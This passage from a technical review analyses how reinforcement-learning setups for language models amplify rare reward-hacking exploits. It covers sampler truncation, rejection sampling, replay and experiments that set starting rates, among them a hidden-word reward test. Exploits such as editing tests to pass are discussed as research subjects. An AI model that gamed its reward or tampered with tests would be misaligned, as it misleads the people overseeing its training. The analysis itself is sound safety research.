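The fix is to compute the gradient from the same distribution the sampler used. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes recording which tokens the sampler kept at each position and applying the same mask during the update. *Stale but Stable* (2026) expresses this as setting the logits of excluded tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. If each context has separate logits, the update then leaves an excluded token's logit unchanged, so training can no longer raise it by accident, and the exploit can be amplified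 only through other contexts or other wordings. For temperature, the equivalent fix is to divide the logits by the sampling temperature when computing the gradient.

DeepSeek says it truncates partly to keep extremely improbable tokens from becoming training targets. Such tokens include a single-token exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and an unusual word that a rare good idea depends on.

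### Settings in recipes and libraries

Most open training libraries sample from the full distribution by default. Wang and colleagues read the code of 19 trainers and found that 12 default to temperature 1 with no truncation. ROLL defaults to temperature 0.95, top-p of 0.7 and top-k of 50, and does not correct for these settings in the gradient. Under them, a token with a probability of at least 70 percent after the temperature is applied is the only one the sampler can choose. In Megatron-LM, the default comes partly from the model's own configuration file, which sets top-k to 20 for Qwen3. Older releases of TRL and EasyR1, and Unsloth's example notebooks, included recipes that truncated with top-k of 50, top-p of 0.99 or min-p of 0.1. Min-p drops tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's. A user who copied one of these recipes may have excluded rare tokens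 without meaning to.

Wang and colleagues also classified 105 technical reports, papers and public recipes:

| Sampler used for training rollouts | Number of reports and recipes |
|---|---|
| No truncation, and a temperature that the gradient also applies | 46 |
| Truncation without a correction in the gradient | 5 |
| Truncation with a correction | 2 |
| A temperature that the gradient ignores | 2 |
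| Not disclosed | 50 |

Truncation is uncommon among the 55 that disclose their sampler. But most technical reports on large models are in the undisclosed group, so these figures are weak evidence about the largest runs. DeepSeek, Microsoft, Xiaomi and Cognition all describe replaying the sampler's mask, which suggests that they truncate at least some of their training rollouts. In the research literature, *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) calls temperature 1 the default. *Stale but Stable* uses temperature 1 and turns off top-p and top-k to avoid the mismatch.

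### Experiments that vary the sampler during training

There is little experimental evidence. Several groups have varied the temperature or truncation of training rollouts, but they mostly reported accuracy on tasks the model could already solve fairly often. None of the experiments below tracks a behavior that the model sampled less than 1 percent of the time at the start of training.

The results mildly favor sampling at a temperature of 1 or higher. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared 0.6 with 1.0 on an early version of a 32-billion-parameter model and found slower learning at 0.6. It also warns that very high temperatures can produce groups in which every response is wrong. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that low temperatures can limit exploration, especially early in training. The gains from a higher temperature can be small, though. In *TGRL* (2026), raising the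 temperature of ordinary GRPO improved average accuracy by 0.5 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model and 1.1 percent for a 32-billion-parameter one. In *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the accuracy of a GRPO baseline ranged from 38.0 to 42.0 percent across rollout temperatures.

In the most direct test of truncation, Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026, *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PPO on two grid puzzles, Sokoban and FrozenLake, and varied only the sampler. They did five runs per setting. The table shows the share of single attempts that succeeded after training.

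| Sampler during training | Sokoban | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.7% | 26.3% |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 46.5% | 63.7% |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 47.3% | 61.9% |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 42.5% | 66.4% |
| Top-k of 20 | 45.5% | 61.3% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 57.4% | 62.8% |

Truncation made little difference, and only Sokoban showed some benefit from a higher temperature. The 95 percent confidence intervals often extended 10 points or more on either side, so moderate effects could have gone unnoticed. Also, a model that solves a fifth of its puzzles before training doesn't need improbable tokens to find a rewarded solution. The result matches the ten-choice example, but the single-token case remains untested.

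Oh and colleagues came closer to testing rare behaviors with a sampler that raises the temperature on prompts the model keeps failing and lowers it on prompts it solves, within a range of 0.67 to 1.5. Groups of attempts with no success became less common for most of training. The starting model solved one Sokoban puzzle in 4 of 128 attempts. After ordinary PPO, four of the five trained models never solved it in 128 attempts. With the adaptive sampler, all five did, and two solved it reliably. The puzzle is a single example chosen to show the method's benefit, and its starting rate of 3 percent is about 300 times 1 in 10,000. Still, it shows that ordinary training can lose a behavior the starting model could produce, even without truncation.

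## Rejection sampling and expert iteration with rare successes

The methods so far turn each rollout into a gradient update and then discard it. A developer can instead collect the rollouts that earned a reward and fine-tune the model on them, as if a person had written them. Researchers call this rejection sampling, and it usually runs as a loop:

1. The model writes many answers to each prompt.
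2. A grader checks the answers, and those that pass go into a training set.
3. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of those answers, often over several epochs (passes through the set).
4. The fine-tuned model writes the next round of answers.

A rare behavior still has to appear in step 1. Once a successful sample of it is in the training set, that sample has the same weight as any common success, and the model can train on it many times.

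### Main forms

The loop comes from expert iteration, which Anthony et al. and Silver et al. developed in 2017 for board games. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) applied it to language models and compared three ways of choosing answers: keeping every answer with the correct final result, keeping one correct answer per problem at random, and keeping the answer that a learned reward model scored highest. Training on the highest-scoring of *n* answers is called best-of-n distillation.

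Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, outlines the other forms:

- STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning leads to a correct answer.
- RAFT (Dong and colleagues, 2023) trains only on samples with a positive reward.
- ReST (Gulcehre and colleagues, 2023) alternates between sampling from the current model and improving the model on those samples.

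Rejection sampling and expert iteration tend to sample each prompt many times before they update the model. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), expert iteration drew 96 answers per question before its first update, while PPO drew four answers per question at a time.

### The exploit's share after filtering

Let the exploit have a starting rate of $p$, and let honest attempts succeed with probability $s$. The filter removes the failures, so the exploit's share of the kept answers is

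$$\frac{p}{p+s}$$

If $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and $s$ is 20 percent, about 1 in 2,000 of the kept answers use the exploit. A model that fits those answers perfectly uses the exploit five times as often as before.

The honest solution also becomes five times as common, so the exploit is still 2,000 times rarer than it. The next round has no failures left to remove, so the exploit's rate stays at 1 in 2,000. If each round fits the data only partly, the exploit takes several rounds to reach that rate but does not exceed it.

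Under the growth laws, ordinary policy gradient would instead lower the exploit's rate to about 1 in 18,000 by the time the model solves 95 percent of attempts honestly.

If the model never solves a prompt honestly, only exploits can enter the training set for that prompt. If each answer has a 0.01 percent chance of being an exploit, the chance of sampling at least one is about 1 percent with 96 answers and 34 percent ($1-0.9999^{4096}$) with 4,096.

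The exploit's share of the kept answers then depends heavily on the rule for choosing among successes. Suppose a training set has 1,000 prompts. The model solves 900 of them honestly in 20 percent of samples and never solves the other 100 honestly. On every prompt, 1 in 10,000 samples succeeds through the exploit. The table gives the exploit's approximate expected share under each rule. The row for duplicates assumes 40 equally likely honest answers per solvable prompt and a single wording for the exploit.

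| Answers kept | 64 answers per prompt | 4,096 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Every success | 0.056% | 0.056% |
| Every success, without duplicates | 0.065% | 0.9% |
| One random success per prompt | 0.12% | 3.6% |

Sampling more answers leaves the exploit's share unchanged if the developer keeps every success. If the developer keeps only one success per prompt, the share rises with more sampling, because the solvable prompts can't add more than 900 examples while more of the unsolvable prompts yield an exploit. At 4,096 answers, the share exceeds the roughly 1 percent of cheating in the supervised data covered in a later section. Removing duplicates has a similar but weaker effect, and almost none when answers contain long reasoning, since no two are identical.

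Saving successes from earlier rounds also raises the exploit's share. *Solving math word problems* added each round's samples to a growing set. With 64 new answers per prompt in each round and one success kept per prompt, ten rounds would raise the exploit's share from 0.12 percent to about 0.7 percent, even if the model's exploit rate never changed.

In best-of-n distillation, an exploit could score higher than every honest answer, for example when the grader measures speed. The best of 64 answers is then the exploit whenever any of the 64 is, which happens with probability $1-(1-p)^{64}$. If the model fits the chosen answers perfectly each time, the exploit's rate rises from 0.01 percent to 0.64 percent after one round, 34 percent after two and nearly 100 percent after three. By contrast, the rate of an exploit that only ties with honest answers stops rising at 1 in 2,000.

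### When filtering ignores rarity

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which introduced MaxRL, gives the mathematics behind the claim that a kept success counts fully however rare it was. If $q$ is a prompt's success probability, then

$$\nabla_\theta \log q = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\big|\;y \text{ succeeds}\big]$$

The right side is the average gradient over successful answers only, which one step of fine-tuning on kept answers estimates. It is $1/q$ times the ordinary policy gradient, so on a prompt where only the exploit succeeds and the model samples it with probability 1 in 10,000, the expected gradient from kept answers is 10,000 times as large.

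In the two-action problem, training repeatedly on one kept exploit raises its probability to one half after about $5/\eta$ updates, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Ordinary policy gradient needs about $5{,}000/\eta$ updates to reach the same probability, according to its growth law. Filtering reduces the number of updates, but the model still needs 10,000 rollouts on average to find the first exploit.

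This advantage applies within a single prompt. Kept answers usually go into one pool, where a prompt with 100 successes has 100 times the influence of a prompt with one. The pooling multiplies each prompt's gradient by $q$ again, so the first step on the pool points, on average, in the same direction as ordinary policy gradient. Keeping one success per prompt out of $K$ answers gives the prompt a weight of

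$$\frac{1-(1-q)^K}{q}$$

relative to ordinary policy gradient. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* derives the same weight for MaxRL. The table applies the formula to the two kinds of prompt in the example and adds GRPO for comparison.

| Method | Weight of a prompt only the exploit solves | Weight of a prompt with 20% honest success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kept successes in one pool | 1 | 1 | 1 |
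| GRPO with division by the standard deviation, groups of 16 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| One success per prompt, from 64 answers | 64 | 5 | 13 |
| One success per prompt, from 4,096 answers | 3,400 | 5 | 670 |

Only the ratio matters much, because the learning rate sets the overall scale. By this measure, rejection sampling favors rare successes slightly less than GRPO does when it uses a single pool, and far more when it caps the samples per prompt.

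Other policy-gradient methods also use success-based weights. *ANCORA* (2026), which trains a model to write its own questions, uses the weights from MaxRL. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) analyzes a stricter rule that rewards a rollout only if it is the sole success in its group. In the worked example, a single exploit in a group of 16 would be rewarded 3.5 percent of the time if honest attempts have a 20 percent success rate, and every time if they never succeed.

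### Replaying past successes

Replay means saving successful rollouts and mixing them into later training batches. In robotics, *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) keeps a separate store of successful attempts and draws 20 percent of each batch from it, because only 2 to 5 percent of early attempts succeed. Human demonstrations fill the store at the start.

For language models, *DRIFT* (2026) saves up to three successes per training example and replays one when a new group contains none. Suppose a run finds a 1-in-10,000 exploit on some prompt, then samples 30 more groups of 16 responses to that prompt. Without replay, the chance of seeing the exploit again is about 5 percent if its rate doesn't change. With replay, the exploit could appear in all 30 groups. *DRIFT* fills its store only during the first epochs, so it would not replay an exploit that the model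 discovers later.

*RLEP* (2025) first trains a model until its performance settles and saves its rollouts. It then restarts from scratch and mixes those rollouts with fresh ones. If the first run ended up using an exploit, the second run would train on examples of it from the first step, however rarely the restarted model sampled it.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested what replay adds once a model has found a success. He trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on physics problems with a variant of GRPO and returned repeatedly to 60 hard problems. The solve rate on those problems rose from 10 to 28 percent without replay and to 31 percent with it. Solve rates did not improve on the other 293 hard training problems or on the held-out problems. Yang concludes that replay shortens the wait for reinforcement, but that the first success is the bottleneck. Since the problems started with solve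 rates of several percent on average, the test is weak evidence about a 1-in-10,000 behavior, where the wait between successes is much longer and replay might help more.

Replay can also make policy-gradient training unstable. As with truncated sampling, the baseline no longer cancels out of the average update when the rollouts come from a different distribution. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, show that on older rollouts the average update follows the gradient of

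$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{+}\,\|\,\hat\pi)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

times a weight for each prompt. Here $\hat\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi$ is the model that wrote the rollouts, $\pi^{+}$ is $\pi$ restricted to its successful answers, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term pulls the model toward past successes. The second comes from the baseline and pushes the model away from everything the older model wrote, so small differences between the two models grow.

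One experiment replayed the full archive of a MaxRL run on mathematics, including the failures. Accuracy on a benchmark of 500 problems dropped to nearly zero by step 100. With a correction for the mismatch between the model that generated the archive and the model being trained, accuracy kept up with the original run until about step 600 and then dropped sharply. Supervised training on the same archive was stable, which suggests that a stored exploit is safer to replay as a supervised example than as a policy-gradient rollout. Methods that mix a few old successes into mostly fresh rollouts should be more stable than replaying the whole archive.

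### Comparisons with policy gradients

The calculations above suggest that rejection sampling with one pool does not help much on hard prompts, and Chaudhry's results are consistent with this. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 counting problems of mixed difficulty, with 19,200 answers for each method. Rejection sampling drew all its answers from the original model, while GRPO drew them from the model as it improved over 300 steps. Chaudhry tried nine settings for each rejection-sampling variant and only one for GRPO.

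GRPO raised accuracy on test problems from 67.3 to 78.8 percent, while rejection sampling reached 69.6 percent. The difference was largest on the hard third of the test, where the untrained model scored 29.0 percent. On those problems, three variants of rejection sampling scored between 23.3 and 29.7 percent, and GRPO scored between 40.7 and 58.0 percent.

Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 training prompts but only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers, or 7.5 percent. Chaudhry suggests that limiting the number of answers kept per prompt might narrow the gap but did not test this. A limit of one would have left 95 training examples, since five prompts had no correct answer.

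Drawing new samples from the latest model also matters. Three rounds of rejection sampling done this way recovered 3.2 points of GRPO's 10.9-point lead on a subset of the prompts. That gain is not much larger than the 2.3-point change Chaudhry saw when re-evaluating the same model on a different machine. Chaudhry reports that Xiong and colleagues (2025) found RAFT competitive with GRPO and PPO when it drew new samples at every iteration from about 860,000 problems. So Chaudhry's result is stronger evidence against filtering one batch of old samples than against filtering in general.

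*Echo Chamber* (2025) also found that expert iteration trailed PPO. It used models with 150 million parameters, drew 64 answers per problem and removed duplicates. After three rounds, accuracy on grade-school math was below 45 percent, compared with 60 percent after PPO. Each round restarted the fine-tuning from the original model, which the paper hypothesizes slowed the shift toward one dominant answer format. If so, restarts would also slow the amplification of an exploit, because each one would undo the change in the model and leave only the change in the data.

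MaxRL, by contrast, did better than policy gradients when successes were rare. It weights its samples and draws fresh ones at every step, which fixes both weaknesses of Chaudhry's rejection sampling. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* trained an image classifier on ImageNet, where a random guess among the 1,000 classes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. REINFORCE made no real progress even with many samples per image, while MaxRL did nearly as well as supervised training on the correct labels. In a maze task with a small transformer, MaxRL with 4 rollouts per prompt beat RLOO with 128.

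MaxRL's advantage took longer to appear on a fixed set of grade-school math problems. GRPO and RLOO reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 epochs, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30.

### Exploits in saved data

Rejection sampling never penalizes a failure, so it also never penalizes an exploit that the grader passes. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) warns that repeated rounds can make a model collapse onto high-scoring patterns, even unnatural ones. The best-of-n calculation above supports this for exploits that score higher than honest answers, but not for exploits that only tie with them.

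None of these comparisons tracked a reward hack through filtered data. The closest evidence comes from the supervised half of Sheng and colleagues' experiment, which trained a fresh copy of the starting model on the archived answers, both right and wrong, without a reward. When trained on the batches in their original order, the copy stayed within 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points of the original run on four benchmarks.

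Training on the last batch alone was often enough to close most of the gap with the final model. On a logic puzzle, the starting model trailed the final one by 71.9 points, and repeated training on the last of 1,000 batches cut the gap to 0.9 points. Training on earlier batches afterward could undo the gain. When Sheng and colleagues replayed the archive in reverse, accuracy on the mathematics benchmark rose from about 57 to 70 percent in 100 updates, then fell back to 57 as the copy reached the older answers. In another test, a model with 0.6 billion parameters learned from the answers of a model with 1.7 billion.

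Unfiltered supervised training copies a behavior at whatever rate it has in the data. If the last batch of the original run consisted mostly of exploits, a fresh model would presumably learn the exploit from a few thousand of those answers, even if its own starting rate were 1 in 10,000. Filtering by the original reward would not prevent this, because exploits pass that filter.

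## Experiments that set the starting rate

Only experiments can show how many successes a run needs before the behavior spreads, since calculation gives just the expected number. Researchers have measured this by choosing the starting rate, either by writing the text a model trains on before reinforcement learning or by rewarding an output the model already produces at a known rate.

Two studies from 2026 used these methods and reached conclusions that look contradictory. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues at the University of Deusto in Spain found that most runs with too few successes learn nothing. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints*, a blog post from Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted reinforcement learning, reports that exploits have "no rarity floor" and that a low starting rate only slows them down.

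### A game with changed rules

The Deusto models learned a text game in which the player has to get past one to three obstacles to leave a room. Two tools lie next to each obstacle. A locked chest, for example, normally opens with a key, and the other tool does nothing. The key fails 20 percent of the time, and the game then prints only "nothing". In some games the rule has changed, so the key never works and the other tool does. The message is the same in both cases, so the player can't tell from it whether the key failed by chance or the rule has changed.

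The best policy is to switch tools after enough failures. If 5 percent of rules have changed, the probability of a changed rule after $k$ failures is

$$\pi(k)=\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times 0.2^{k}}$$

which is 21 percent after one failure, 57 percent after two and 87 percent after three. When the player has one try left, the other tool wins with probability $\pi(k)$ and the key with probability $0.8\,(1-\pi(k))$. Switching is therefore better once $\pi(k)$ passes 44 percent, which happens after the second failure.

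Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues generated 9 million games for each training corpus, using two kinds of simulated player. One switches with probability $\pi(k)$, and the other waits for a fourth failure. They varied the mix to set how often players switched after two failures, using seven levels from 1 in 23 such decisions to 1 in 23,000. At each level they trained ten models from scratch, each with 10.7 million parameters.

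They then trained the models with GRPO, without dividing advantages by the standard deviation and without a KL penalty. Each run had 200 steps of 512 attempts (102,400 in total), in groups of 4, 16 or 64. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the player left the room within a limit of four to seven moves. The games in the corpus allowed 20 moves, enough to try both tools, so with that limit every attempt would have won and the rewards would have carried no information.

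The switch is much rarer per attempt than per decision. The rule has changed on only 5 percent of problems. Fetching both tools, failing twice, switching and leaving also takes six moves, and the limit allows that many on only half of the problems. So a player can win by switching after two failures on about 1 problem in 40. Where the switch appears in the text in 1 of 230 decisions, roughly 1 attempt in 10,000 should win by switching, about the same rate as the exploit in the programming example.

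### All nine rules or none

The researchers tested nine obstacle-and-tool rules. They counted a rule as learned if the model's probability of switching after two or three failures rose by more than 5 percentage points. They computed this probability from the model's token probabilities, because sampling would almost never catch a switch with a probability of 1 in 100,000.

Of the 210 runs, 138 learned none of the nine rules, 53 learned all of them, and 19 learned some. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that, because all the rules have the same structure, the model represents the switch as one shared mechanism, so a success on any rule strengthens switching on the others. They did not look inside the models to check. The growth law for exact gradients offers a second reason why so few runs learned only some of the rules, since a run of fixed length seldom ends during the short, steep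 part of the curve.

As described earlier, training made a very rare switch even rarer. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) derives the probability of drawing the kind of group that causes this, one that contains both successes and failures but misses the rare correct answer. The probability rises with group size and then falls. For a behavior with a rate of 1 in 10,000 and an honest success rate of one half, it is 87 percent in groups of 4, 99.8 percent in groups of 16 and 97 percent in groups of 256.

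*Echo Chamber* describes an earlier case in which changing the pretraining mixture reversed the outcome. The researchers pretrained models on mathematics solutions in two formats, then trained them with PPO. With one mixture, the model moved to the first format within one epoch, although it had started out using that format less often. When they doubled the amount of data in the second format, the model settled on that format instead.

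### Counting successful groups

To predict which runs would learn the switch, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues first measured, for each problem $i$, the probability $q_i$ that one attempt by the untrained-by-reward model switches after two or three failures and wins. If the run shows each problem $r$ times in groups of $N$, the expected number of successful groups is

$$D=\sum_i r\left[1-(1-q_i)^N\right]$$

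They found that the count of successful groups predicted the outcomes better than either the expected number of winning attempts or the expected number of distinct problems with at least one winning attempt.

Group size explains why the counts differ. With groups of 256, a run of 102,400 attempts covers 400 problems, and switching after two failures is rewarded on only about 10 of them, so the run can't contain many more than 10 successful groups however often the model switches. With groups of 4, the same number of attempts covers 25,600 problems, and switching is rewarded on about 640. Large groups are a disadvantage here for the same reason as when a loophole exists on only a few prompts. By contrast, *SimHack* (2026), a study of coding tasks, found that reward hacking began earlier with more rollouts per prompt. Both results can hold if the coding runs kept the number of prompts per step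 fixed, since more rollouts per prompt then mean more rollouts in total.

A run "takes off", in the Deusto terminology, if it learns more than half of the nine rules. The researchers fitted the probability of this to 400 runs:

$$P(\text{take-off})=1-\exp\!\big(-\exp(-5.75+3.47\log_{10}D)\big)$$

The chance of take-off reaches one half at about 35 successful groups. The fitted law is approximately $1-\exp(-(D/45)^{1.5})$, where $D$ is the number of successful groups. If each success had the same independent chance of setting off the take-off, the exponent would be 1. The larger exponent makes take-off less likely after only a few successes. At five successful groups, the fitted law gives about 4 percent, while a law with an exponent of 1 and the same midpoint would give about 9 percent.

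### Repeated problems, larger budgets and restarts

The law underestimated how often runs would take off when problems were repeated. With groups of 4 and a fixed number of groups, the researchers used fewer problems and showed each one more often. Based on the count, the law predicted that about 6 of 10 runs would take off in every case.

| Times each problem appears | Runs that took off, out of 10 |
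|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 |
| 32 | 10 |
| 64 | 10 |

The count assumes that the model's chance of success on a problem stays at its starting value, but it grows as the problem is repeated in training. After 100 steps, the chance of a winning switch had grown about sixfold on problems that had appeared eight times in the run and about 2.5-fold on problems that hadn't appeared. When no problems were repeated, the chance on separate evaluation problems fell to 0.7 of its starting value over the same 100 steps. Developers often train on a fixed set of prompts for several epochs, so their runs may need fewer successful groups than the law predicts.

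A larger budget also helped. When the switch appeared in 1 of 230 decisions in the corpus, no run with groups of 4 took off on the original budget, but 9 of 10 did with eight times the budget, or 819,200 attempts. For a switch ten times rarer, the researchers calculate that about 40 times the original budget would be needed for half the runs to take off. From that figure, the starting rate works out to about 1 winning attempt in 115,000 for the rarer switch and about 1 in 12,000 for the more common one, which is close to the estimate above. The experiment is therefore nearly a direct test of a 1-in-10,000 behavior, at least in a very small model.

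Splitting the larger budget into separate runs was worse than spending it on one:

| How the run spent 1,600 steps | Seeds with at least one take-off, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 run of 1,600 steps | 9 |
| 2 runs of 800 steps | 7 |
| 4 runs of 400 steps | 5 |
| 8 runs of 200 steps | 3 |

Each restart discards the previous run's progress. If the eight short runs were independent and equally likely to take off, three of ten seeds taking off would imply about a 4 percent chance per run, although ten seeds are too few to estimate this precisely.

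Continuing a run that had not amplified the behavior succeeded in 21 of 30 cases, compared with 9 of 10 for runs of the same length from the starting model. The researchers couldn't distinguish this difference from chance, and they advise continuing a failed run rather than starting again. For a developer trying to avoid an exploit, the result also means a model with no visible exploit after 200 steps may still learn it with more training.

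### Changing the training recipe

Next, the researchers changed the recipe in twelve ways and repeated seven of the tests under each change. Including those with the original recipe, there were 910 runs in total. In every setting, the number of successful groups predicted take-off better than the number of attempts or problems, but the threshold changed.

| Change | Successful groups needed, relative to the original recipe |
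|---|---|
| Learning rate two to four times lower, or plain gradient descent in place of AdamW | 2 to 3 times as many |
| KL penalty with a weight of 1 | About 1.5 times as many |
| Advantages divided by the group's standard deviation | About 1.5 times as many |
| KL penalty and division together | About the same |
| No gradient clipping | No detectable difference |
| Models with 1.3 million or 85 million parameters | No detectable difference |

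Dividing by the standard deviation did not lower the threshold, even though it enlarges a lone success's advantage, possibly because it enlarges the update from a group with one failure by just as much. In this game, the familiar tool wins most attempts, so many groups have only a few failures, and their larger updates favor the familiar tool. When the researchers combined division with the KL penalty, the larger reward term may have offset the penalty's pull toward the starting model.

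A single curve fitted to all the settings could predict outcomes for unseen recipes that lay between fitted ones, such as one with a higher learning rate, but it failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues therefore don't present 35 as a general constant. They used one invented world with 108 words, one kind of rare action, and models of up to 85 million parameters. They did not test PPO or other kinds of reward.

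They also tried OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Its final version won 60 percent of normal games, and most of its losses came from replies that weren't valid moves. They therefore could not run reinforcement learning on it or count its successful groups.

### Rewarding a hidden word

Prime Intellect left the starting model as it was and chose rewards with different starting rates. It trained Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about 1 billion parameters, to write short texts, and gave extra reward whenever a text contained a particular word. The prompt never mentioned the word. The total reward was

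$$(1-w)\times\text{visible score}+w\times\text{hidden score}$$

where the visible score measures how well the text follows the prompt's instructions, the hidden score is 1 if the word appears and 0 otherwise, and $w$ sets the hidden score's weight. A program can check for the word without error, so the experiment avoids disputes over what counts as a hack.

To vary the starting rate, Prime Intellect asked a model for a story about an ancient forest, with no other instructions, and rewarded one word per run. Each run had 100 steps of 128 rollouts, or 12,800 rollouts in all. The table also lists how many of those stories would contain the word if its rate never changed.

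| Rewarded word | Starting rate | Expected appearances at a constant rate | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 20 | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 40 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 60 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 200 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 1,000 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 10,700 | 0 |

Every word became common, even "Tuesday", which has no natural connection to forests. Prime Intellect observes that each doubling of the rate saves three to five steps above about 1 percent, and that the relationship "flattens" below that. In the table, however, the relationship appears to steepen at the lowest rates. Each halving of the rate added about 3 steps between "forgotten" and "midnight", but the halving from "copper" to "Tuesday" added at least 55. The times fall between those predicted by the two growth laws for exact gradients.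 Under a constant-rate law, "Tuesday" would have reached one half only a few steps after "copper". If the waiting time were proportional to $1/p$, "copper" would have taken 90 steps, judging by "midnight".

Training on "Tuesday" also changed the rest of the stories. Nine other words that Prime Intellect tracked shifted by more than 5 percentage points, and "iron" rose by 20. Training on "copper" changed almost nothing else. According to Prime Intellect, this is because "copper" fits into an ordinary forest story, as in a copper key, while a story that mentions Tuesday tends to be of a different sort. Such shifts are expected when an update strengthens every token of a rewarded rollout and the successful rollouts share more than the rewarded word.

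### Three phases of a takeover

In a separate test with the word "silver" and more detailed writing instructions, Prime Intellect describes three phases:

- In the baseline phase, the word almost never appears, so the hidden reward hardly varies within a group and gives no gradient.
- In the fast ramp, the word's rate climbs from near zero to about one half in roughly 20 steps.
- After liftoff, nearly every text contains the word, and the hidden reward stops varying again.

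The hidden reward varied most within two steps of liftoff, when the word's rate was between 0.34 and 0.58. This follows from arithmetic, since a reward of 0 or 1 varies most when half the rollouts earn it, and Prime Intellect defines liftoff as passing one half. The peak therefore confirms that a takeover is under way but gives no early warning. For a 1-in-10,000 exploit, the baseline phase is what matters, and the variance there is close to zero.

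### The effect of the visible task

Prime Intellect then changed how the visible score worked, keeping the prompts and the hidden word the same. The instructions included writing exactly five sentences and using no commas.

| Visible score | How it behaved | Steps until half the texts contained the hidden word |
|---|---|---|
| All checks must pass | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
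| Any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hidden word spread fastest when nearly every text got the same visible score, because differences in reward between rollouts then came almost entirely from the hidden word. It spread more slowly when the model could still improve at the visible task. Prime Intellect's explanation is that each step provides a limited amount of information, which the two rewards compete for. If the training code divides advantages by their standard deviation, variation in the visible score also shrinks the hidden word's advantage, as the style score did in the earlier example.

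In another run, Prime Intellect added an instruction not to use any word containing the letter "v", which rules out "silver". The hidden word became more likely to take over because the instruction also capped the visible score, leaving the model less to gain from the intended task.

The differences between the runs are modest, and some may be chance, since the post gives only one result per setting. In a separate set of runs on system prompts, the ordinary setup reached liftoff at step 64, compared with step 58 for the average of all checks in the table. If both runs used the same settings, this six-step difference is larger than the difference between the two runs whose visible score was already perfect.

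The system prompts also show how hard it can be to keep a behavior rare. An instruction not to write about metals or metallic colors moved liftoff from step 64 to step 41 in the 1-billion-parameter model, and from step 66 to step 53 in the 3-billion-parameter version. Prime Intellect suggests that naming metals makes "silver" more likely, even in an instruction to avoid them. The post doesn't report starting rates under each prompt, which would test this explanation.

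### Is there a rarity floor?

Prime Intellect's evidence covers only rates well above 1 in 10,000. At a rate of 0.16 percent, 12,800 rollouts (100 steps of 128) contain about 20 appearances of the word "Tuesday". At 1 in 10,000, they would contain 1.3 on average, and 28 percent of runs would contain none. Under the Deusto law, a run at this lower rate has about a 0.5 percent chance of take-off. A run of this length therefore provides little evidence about exploits ten times rarer than "Tuesday".

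The starting rates themselves are also uncertain. All six published percentages equal a whole number of hits out of 640, which is five batches of 128:

| Word | Published rate | Implied hits out of 640 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 1 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 2 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 3 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 10 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 50 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 535 |

This is an inference from the rounding, since Prime Intellect doesn't publish its sample size. If it is right, the rate for "Tuesday" comes from a single story, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 115. The data can't establish that "Tuesday" started out rarer than "ocean". Prime Intellect chose the six words by trial and error and doesn't report how many it rejected, so the table may also overstate how reliably training amplifies rare words.

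Given these limits, the two studies agree better than their conclusions suggest. Prime Intellect's *Advanced Configurations*, the manual for its training service, gives a sample setup with 8 rollouts per prompt. With groups that small, nearly every appearance of the word would fall in a group of its own. If all of them did, "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean" would have about 20, 40 and 60 expected successful groups, and the Deusto law would give them chances of 25, 56 and 78 percent of taking off. The probability of all three taking off would be about 11 percent, which is unremarkable.

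Prime Intellect's setup should also have needed fewer successes. The forest test repeated a single prompt, and repetition raised the number of take-offs in the Deusto runs. The story prompt gave no other instructions, so little else competed for the update. A text can also contain "silver" or "Tuesday" and still do everything the prompt asks, while a model that switches tools has to stop using the familiar one. An exploit that edits the tests replaces the honest solution, so in this respect it is more like switching tools.

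The Deusto threshold is a minimum for the starting rate multiplied by the number of groups, not for the starting rate alone, and eight times the budget was enough to get the switch past it. A run of fixed length will still probably end in the baseline phase if the behavior is rare enough.

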